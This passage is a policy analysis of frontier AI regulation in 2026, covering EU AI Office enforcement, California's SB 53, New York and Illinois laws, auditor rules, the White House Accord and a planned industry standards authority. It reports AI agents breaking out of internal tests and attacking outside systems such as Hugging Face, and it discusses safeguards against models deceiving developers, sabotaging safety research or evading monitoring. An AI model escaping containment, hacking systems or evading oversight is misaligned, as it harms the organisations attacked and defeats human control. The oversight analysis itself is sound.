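The AI Office needs staff to use these powers. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints. Companies that build products on another company's model can use the complaints channel when the developer won't hand over its testing records, an option that GSA's contractors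 lack.

### The first requests and the summer's incidents

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. Most of the requests concerned copyright and summaries of training data. In a smaller set, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release.

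In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms as recipients, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She told the agency that competition could push companies to release products they hadn't tested enough.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about the incidents in which their models broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. The Office asked how many incidents there were, which ones affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

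Virkkunen said both companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing. The reporting requirement can't help much when a company hasn't noticed an incident.

Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined anyone or restricted a model.

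A formal case would have to settle whether the Act covers these incidents. Lawyers disagree, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during internal tests. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks from developing a systemic-risk model as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

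The Commission's reading fits the purpose of Article 55 better. If development were wholly exempt, a company would have no duties under Article 55 for a dangerous model until launch, even if the model had already attacked someone. The companies could answer that assessing a model before launch is a condition for selling it and doesn't bring every experiment under the Act. That answer is stronger for a model never sold in Europe than for one that European customers were using while the company tested it. The code applies during development, and both companies signed it, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law.

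In the Anthropic cases, according to KultureGeek, the model reached the real internet because Irregular, Anthropic's outside testing partner, had misconfigured the exercise. The code pushes companies to have outside evaluators test powerful, lightly restricted models, so the Commission will also have to decide how responsible a developer is for an evaluator's mistake.

### Whether the code has changed testing

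The safety chapter closely resembles the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, which set out risk levels, matching safeguards and tests before release. It may simply describe what companies were already doing.

That is a reasonable description of the framework rules for those three companies, but it fits others less well. Cohere and xAI both signed the safety chapter, which requires drawing out a model's full abilities and testing at stated times. By METR's count, neither company's own framework included either commitment. Mistral had no public framework, and the chapter requires it to give one to the AI Office if it has a systemic-risk model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the chapter and only secondarily on companies' existing policies, which also suggests that copying those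 policies would not have been enough.

The chapter asks for more outside testing than OpenAI and several other developers were doing when the Future of Life Institute compared them in November 2025.

A year after OpenAI signed the code, however, SecureBio had only four days with Astra. That isn't necessarily a breach, since the code gives 20 days as an example and not a fixed minimum, and OpenAI could argue that SecureBio's reduced assessment needed less time. But the code had no obvious effect on how long SecureBio got. The changes that companies attribute to the Act are mostly about transparency. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) lists watermarks at Anthropic, summaries of training data at OpenAI, and changes to internal governance and risk management at Microsoft. None of the companies told Axios about a new or longer test.

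The public may not see some changes, because companies send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and can keep most of the contents private. In a November open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, signatories including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission already has the legal power to do that by running its own evaluation, but it has not announced one.

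## American laws and their penalties

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so the American laws written for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays its main duties by another year.

### What the three states require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so some models fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in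 the previous calendar year. Most of the testing duties apply to large developers, and the state can fine only them.

New York first defined large developers by computing power, but its final amendments adopted California's revenue test instead. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act lacks the outside audit and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Illinois borrowed heavily from both states' laws and added a yearly audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as the main difference.

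| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier models developed or operated in New York; same revenue test for large developers | Frontier developers, with the main duties on large ones |
| Testing | Company follows its own published framework | Company must have a safety plan | Company carries out its own published framework |
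| Publication | Framework, and a report with each new or substantially modified model | Safety plan and transparency reports | Framework, a report before each new or substantially modified model, and audit results |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | State authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A separate maximum for repeat violations |
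| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, because developers offer their models everywhere. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. A company can probably write one framework for all three states, but it will still answer to several enforcers. The states may also diverge over time, since New York's new office can make its own rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

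SB 53's firmest requirement is that a developer publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

Google's three-week delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 would probably have broken this rule if SB 53 had been in force and the model had been large enough. Google might have argued that the release was experimental, since the law doesn't treat access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model as deployment. But the public was already using the product, so that argument would have been hard to win.

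The rules for updates leave more room for judgement. The law requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so the company again decides for itself when one is due.

Developers don't have to publish a report on a model that only their employees use. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

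"Catastrophic" risk here means only the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition does not cover bias, which the White House pledge included in red-teaming.

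SB 53's definition is stricter than some companies' frameworks in one respect. It excludes information that anyone could already find in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too. Thresholds that compare a model with its competitors are weaker because they allow this excuse.

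### The company's own framework as the legal standard

SB 53 does not name any test that a developer must run. A law could instead require every developer to have fifty novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with a model's help and fifty without it, and to publish both success rates before release. Inspectors could easily check compliance, and readers could compare companies. But the legislature would have to pick the right tasks, and might take years to replace them once developers learned to train for them or attackers found another route.

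California requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The company decides what to promise on each subject.

A law that holds developers to their own promises can punish the more careful developer. If one company has promised a novice trial before every major release and skips one to meet a launch date, it has broken the law. A second company that has promised only to "consider" such trials where appropriate, and has never run any, has probably complied, although it has done less testing. A lawyer for either company would have good reason to recommend vaguer wording, and Stelling and colleagues found plenty of vague wording in the frameworks they scored.

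SB 53 still requires the second company to address all ten subjects, summarise whatever assessments it made of each new model, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about them, so readers should be able to see if it did almost nothing. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

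The company can also change its promises without anyone's approval. When it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause and met this deadline.

The case for this kind of law is that legislators know much less about testing than developers do, and that many developers had already written frameworks. The law makes a published promise legally binding for as long as it remains in effect. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, thinks this is very little to ask, and summed up the requirement as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

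### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Johnston's group made the first public allegation under SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three kinds of test: professional-level hacking challenges, finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on simulated networks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks have no defenders. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was at that level but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

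OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires several safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity. One set is meant to stop the model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, describes these as safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without putting them in place.

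Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI and the Midas Project read the framework differently. The Midas Project thought a High cyber rating was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI said they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

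Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

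I find OpenAI's position on autonomy weaker than its position on the wording. It applied the High rating for hacking because it could not rule out the ability, yet it accepted imperfect tests as sufficient evidence that the ability was missing for autonomy. It may have had better evidence on autonomy than it published, but applying the safeguards in both cases of doubt would have been more cautious.

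SB 53 would probably not excuse a mistake just because OpenAI made it in good faith. Its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so a court would need to decide what the framework required in February. OpenAI's later explanation might help show what the company intended, but if that explanation materially changed the framework, OpenAI also had to publish a revised version and justify the change.

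OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the law's penalty in court.

The penalty for each violation depends on how serious it was, up to a maximum of $1 million. Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions, which would require more than one violation. The law doesn't say how to count violations, for instance whether a month without a required safeguard is one violation or thirty. For a company just large enough to be covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the European maximum is at least €15 million. If OpenAI were found to have broken its own safety rules, the damage to its reputation might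 hurt it more than the fines.

### How the Hugging Face attack reopened the dispute

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, reportedly operating on their own for days. Johnston argued that this was plainly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The attack undermines OpenAI's defence for the models involved, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, since one of the attacking models was newer and the other had not been released.

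Johnston, Calvin and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also argued that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the definition was open to dispute, because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the definition, but said it was conducting a review.

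Whether California could enforce that promise depends partly on which document the law covers. Nolan called the Preparedness Framework voluntary in July, but a company subject to SB 53 must comply with the framework it publishes under the law. Since May, OpenAI has described its Californian and European duties in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, so it could argue that only this newer document is binding. The attorney general could answer that SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that the Preparedness Framework fits this definition whatever OpenAI calls it. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, companies could prevent the state from enforcing their strongest promises by putting them in a second document.

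The attack also tests SB 53's rules on reporting incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's limit is 72 hours. Three of California's four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face attack is not known to have caused any of these.

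The fourth category covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive it, so the exclusion may not apply. It is less clear that breaking through network controls counts as deceiving the developer, so a serious warning could go unreported because nobody was hurt.

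States without a frontier AI law have also criticized OpenAI's testing. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August involving several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its testing environment was actually isolated. That criticism concerns how OpenAI ran the test, which SB 53 regulates only through whatever the company's framework says about it.

### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

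Illinois will require more outside scrutiny than California or New York. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance, Levi and colleagues explain. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

An auditor could have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by asking OpenAI which safeguards were running on the release date, comparing them with the framework, and reporting that the wording could be read two ways. But a yearly audit might have come months after the release. A compliance audit also takes the framework as given, so a company that promises an easy biology test and runs it on time can pass.

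California passed two laws in September 2026 about the people who would do such work, but neither makes developers hire them. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, but the page's summary still describes a commission that the law doesn't create.

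To qualify, an organisation must show the agency which benchmarks and methods it would use. The agency has to consider whether the organisation has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. The organisation can charge those companies market rates, but can't accept payment that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending organisations with conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts will advise on these requirements.

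SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to use one of these organisations, or undergo an audit, to develop or deploy a model in California. The incentive is mainly legal. If someone later sues over harm from a model, a court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer might pay for an audit to have that evidence, especially if insurers or customers ask for it too.

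Illinois made audits compulsory two months before California's law on independent assessments. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the California law a first-in-the-nation framework for these assessments. California may be the first state to plan an official designation for assessors.

The second law, AB 1405, is stricter because it regulates the auditors directly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, without registering with the state. This probably includes checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but probably not voluntary tests of a model's hacking skills, so much of what METR or Irregular does today may not require registration.

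The final text, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets these main rules for registered auditors:

- An auditor can't have a financial, business or other relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and can't audit its own work.
- Nobody may work on the audit if, in the previous 12 months, they had a significant role at the company in the matter under review.
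- The report must describe the limits of the audit, including any important gaps in the evidence or access that the auditor received.
- The auditor must keep the report and the supporting records for at least ten years.

Accenture, which helps promote Anthropic's tools, might break the first of these rules if its embedded work for Anthropic counted as a covered audit. The rule on gaps in access would be useful in cases like SecureBio's four days with Astra. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

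Legislators relaxed the bill before passing it. An earlier version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company afterward could still be tempted to judge it leniently. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, so large accounting firms may enter the market faster than small technical evaluators.

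The agency can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. Developers in Illinois should have been through at least one round of compulsory audits before California's register opens, so California will be able to learn from those audits.

### Federal powers and proposals

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without any law specific to AI. It could challenge a company's false claim that outside experts had red-teamed a model before release, if the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. This could make a voluntary pledge or a system card legally risky. But a company that does no red-teaming and makes no claims about it has not deceived anyone, so this power, like much of SB 53, depends on what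 the company has chosen to say.

In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

The federal government can also make a developer suspend access to a model, as it did with some of Anthropic's models in June 2026. SB 53 gives California no comparable power. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty after a violation, but the law doesn't let anyone stop a release because a test went badly.

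Proposals for national rules include the FRONTIER Act, a draft bill from Anthropic in October 2026, and five rules that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward on 30 November. How much difference any national law would make depends largely on who does the testing, who can block a release and whether state laws stay in force.

Developers currently test their own models under state law, and CAISI tests only the models that companies agree to provide. Compulsory government testing would prevent companies from withholding models from testing, but CAISI would need a much larger budget. A power to block releases would also work badly without independent tests, because the official deciding would rely on results from the company that wanted to launch the model.

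SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a frontier developer. California can also let companies meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule. According to Davis Polk, New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives.

If Congress set a national minimum and let states add to it, Illinois could keep its audits. If Congress replaced state law entirely, developers would have a single set of rules, but the effect on testing would depend on their content. A national law that required companies to publish a framework but not to follow it would protect the public less than California's law does now.

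## The White House Accord and the planned industry standards authority

The Trump administration has so far preferred a voluntary agreement to a national law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

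Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 pledge but not the White House Accord. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and representatives of Microsoft attended the White House gathering that produced the accord, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). xAI, by contrast, had not signed the 2023 pledge.

### What the Accord asks for

The document is two pages long, and one of them is for signatures. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the wording. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

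- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that problems get fixed;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same thing from outside;
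- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Public companies check their accounts in much the same way. Staff run the controls, an internal audit team tests them, an outside firm gives its opinion, and a committee of the board reads the reports. But the Accord has no equivalent of the detailed rules that define a correct set of accounts, which financial auditors can lose their licences for ignoring.

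The Accord makes an important improvement on the 2023 pledge, which covered only public releases, by also covering training, when a model may be running only inside the company. Its clause about hacking is new too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause to a series of incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, including the well-known Hugging Face attack, in which models under test got into outside systems.

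The Accord is vaguer in other respects. None of its four layers mentions red-teaming, sets a time for testing before release, or requires a company to publish anything. It does not define "frontier model," and it lists risks only as examples.

The board committee could also be weak at some companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes at Meta, so directors who oppose him on a launch could lose their seats. OpenAI can probably cite the safety committee that already receives Transluce's full findings.

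The Accord has no legal force and, as Mascellino notes, creates no new regulatory requirements. When a reporter asked Trump whether it was binding, he answered, "I think it's morally binding." Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

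The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and promised to carry them out whether or not anyone requires it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still act against a company that falsely claimed to have been audited.

### The dates agreed in December

The Accord contained no timetable that outsiders could use to check progress. Officials and the six companies agreed on some dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA, which lists SpaceX where the Accord listed xAI.

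By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord.

These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 pledge or most safety frameworks. By early January, anyone can ask Meta or Nvidia for the name of its auditor. But that deadline is for hiring an auditor, and the Accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish an audit or report on it.

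The order of the steps is also odd. A company must hire its auditor up to a month before it must have the minimum standards the auditor would check. It might sensibly use that month to get the auditor's advice on the standards, but the auditor would then be judging rules it had helped write. The board's first review is due on the same day as the standards, so some committees may have little to review beyond a plan. The minimum standards are "internal", which suggests there could be six different sets.

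### Who counts as an auditor

An auditor under the Accord has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a developer has software that reads one in every hundred transcripts of its agents' work, and an auditor confirms that it does and reports that the control is operating as intended. At a second developer with the same software, a different auditor asks whether this sampling would have caught a group of agents plotting over several days, and reports that it wouldn't have. Both developers have satisfied the Accord, but only the second has learned anything about its safety.

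Desai points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She gives the example of a firm reviewing controls it helped to design. She also asks what happens when an evaluator finds a serious vulnerability and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope of the work. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins, defined criteria and an independent check on the assessors' quality.

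A second auditor made a similar appeal three days later in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). According to its summary, a credible market would also protect careful auditors from "being undercut" by those who don't do the work properly.

Both critics sell audits, as Desai's article discloses. Accreditation rules would bring their firms business and could exclude cheaper competitors, as well as small technical groups that lack accreditation but know much more about how models behave. Desai accepts that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, that assurance firms understand controls and evidence, and that neither kind of expertise is enough for every assessment. The critics' interest is a reason to be careful about their remedies, but their description of the gap is accurate, because the Accord's wording on the outside assessor contains no criteria.

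The signatories could build on existing work. They could adopt the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, or state which of the four assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues their audit reached. California will register auditors from 2029, but only for audits that companies need to comply with state law. The companies also agreed in the Accord to meet regularly and write updated safety standards. Three of them had already begun planning a permanent body that would certify auditors.

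### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American "Frontier AI Standards Body". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

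Hassabis used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes rules for its members and can discipline them.

The administration was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The developers had good reason to want a predictable procedure. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the demands were excessive. Sam Altman,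 Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised Hassabis's plan.

The government's involvement then stalled. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator, but Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the idea, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of a report by the American news site The Information. Gold (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against it. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before it would do more.

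On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to create it "without government oversight" and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. On 李's account, it would have four main tasks:

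- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release;
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors and audit organisations.

The third and fourth of these would fill gaps. "Operating as intended" could get an agreed meaning, and someone could object if a company called just any consultant an independent auditor.

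The planners had not settled whether the authority would run tests itself. Some wanted it to supplement CAISI, the government's testing centre, which they thought had too few resources, but they had not agreed how to divide the work. A private body without security clearances would struggle to repeat CAISI's classified tests but could more easily run the large, expensive tests that are unclassified.

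The candidates under discussion to lead the authority included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration; and Arati Prabhakar, who advised the Biden administration. Some of the people on the list had not yet been approached. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Both are well qualified, but METR could need the authority's certificate, and Christiano would be advising on standards for a company that his board oversees.

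The authority does not appear to have launched. Some news aggregators claimed in October that it had, without a reliable source. As of early December, there was no public sign of a founding announcement, a chief executive or a published standard. The plan itself is known largely from unnamed sources, although OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working on a body of this kind. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that her outlet had not verified the report.

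### Who is outside the plan

The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or the many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Any of them could come under the standards later if its models became capable enough, and the authority would write the benchmarks for measuring that capability.

Zuckerberg argues that AI companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, but he signed the Accord and called it "a start". The Accord lets Meta choose its own auditor and write its own internal standards, but three of its competitors would have a large part in writing the standards under the planned authority.

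Huang's objection is more fundamental because he disputes the danger itself. In mid-September he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies involved, so it could lose sales if standards slowed those companies down. This financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but the summer's incidents are hard to dismiss as speculation.

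Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, made the sharpest attack, accusing the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who draws them up, who has a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

A standard might require developers to monitor how customers use a model and cut off anyone who misuses it. OpenAI can do that on its own servers, but a company that publishes its model's weights can't, so the rule would effectively ban its product regardless of how dangerous the model is. But a company also can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, which is a good argument for testing open models more thoroughly before release than closed ones. A fair standard would need to address both points, which is unlikely if no open-model developer helps write it.

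In November, Cohere and Mistral joined OpenAI, Anthropic and six other AI companies in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security", together with Canada, France and four other countries. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Meta did not sign, nor did Google, whose executive proposed the American body. Cohere's signature supports Gomez's claim that he objects to who writes the rules, not to having rules, though the Paris call is no more enforceable than the Accord.

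### How FINRA makes brokers obey

FINRA can discipline its members mainly because they can't leave and stay in business. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. It has more than 3,000 member firms.

FINRA's examiners inspect these firms on a schedule that depends on how risky they are. Members must hand over records and answer questions, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. If an inspection turns up a violation, FINRA can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, after finding, among other things, that it had given millions of customers false or misleading information.

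The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA and can overturn its penalties. A federal appeals court enforced this supervision in 2024, when it stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision.

The planned authority would have few of these powers, at least as sources described it in September.

| Source of obedience | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
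|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Yes, under federal law | No; membership rules undecided |
| Inspections | Yes, with a right to records and testimony | Undecided; it would certify outside auditors and might run tests |
| Fines | Yes | None announced |
| Expulsion | Yes, and the firm can no longer serve the public | None announced; an expelled developer could go on selling |
| Oversight by a federal agency | Yes, by the SEC | No |

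Hassabis's original proposal would have made the review a condition of deployment and put the body under federal oversight. Both depended on the government, and the companies have gone ahead without it. They have mainly kept FINRA's arrangement in which the industry pays and helps write the rules.

Buyers and insurers might still give developers a reason to stay in the authority. If the General Services Administration bought only from certified developers, or insurers charged uncertified ones more, leaving would become expensive. The certificate could then have commercial value long before Congress gave it any legal effect. But neither the General Services Administration nor any insurer is known to have promised to do this.

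Even FINRA's full set of powers doesn't guarantee good supervision. Allen Stanford's investment fraud cost investors billions of dollars. A committee of FINRA's own board found in 2009 that FINRA had received credible warnings about the fraud from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 and had not followed them up properly.

Funding is another difficulty. Hassabis thinks it must be substantial and come mostly from industry, because good testers are expensive and large tests need a lot of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations sees this as the same conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies had before 2008. FINRA addresses the problem with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, though the public members can develop their own conflicts of interest.

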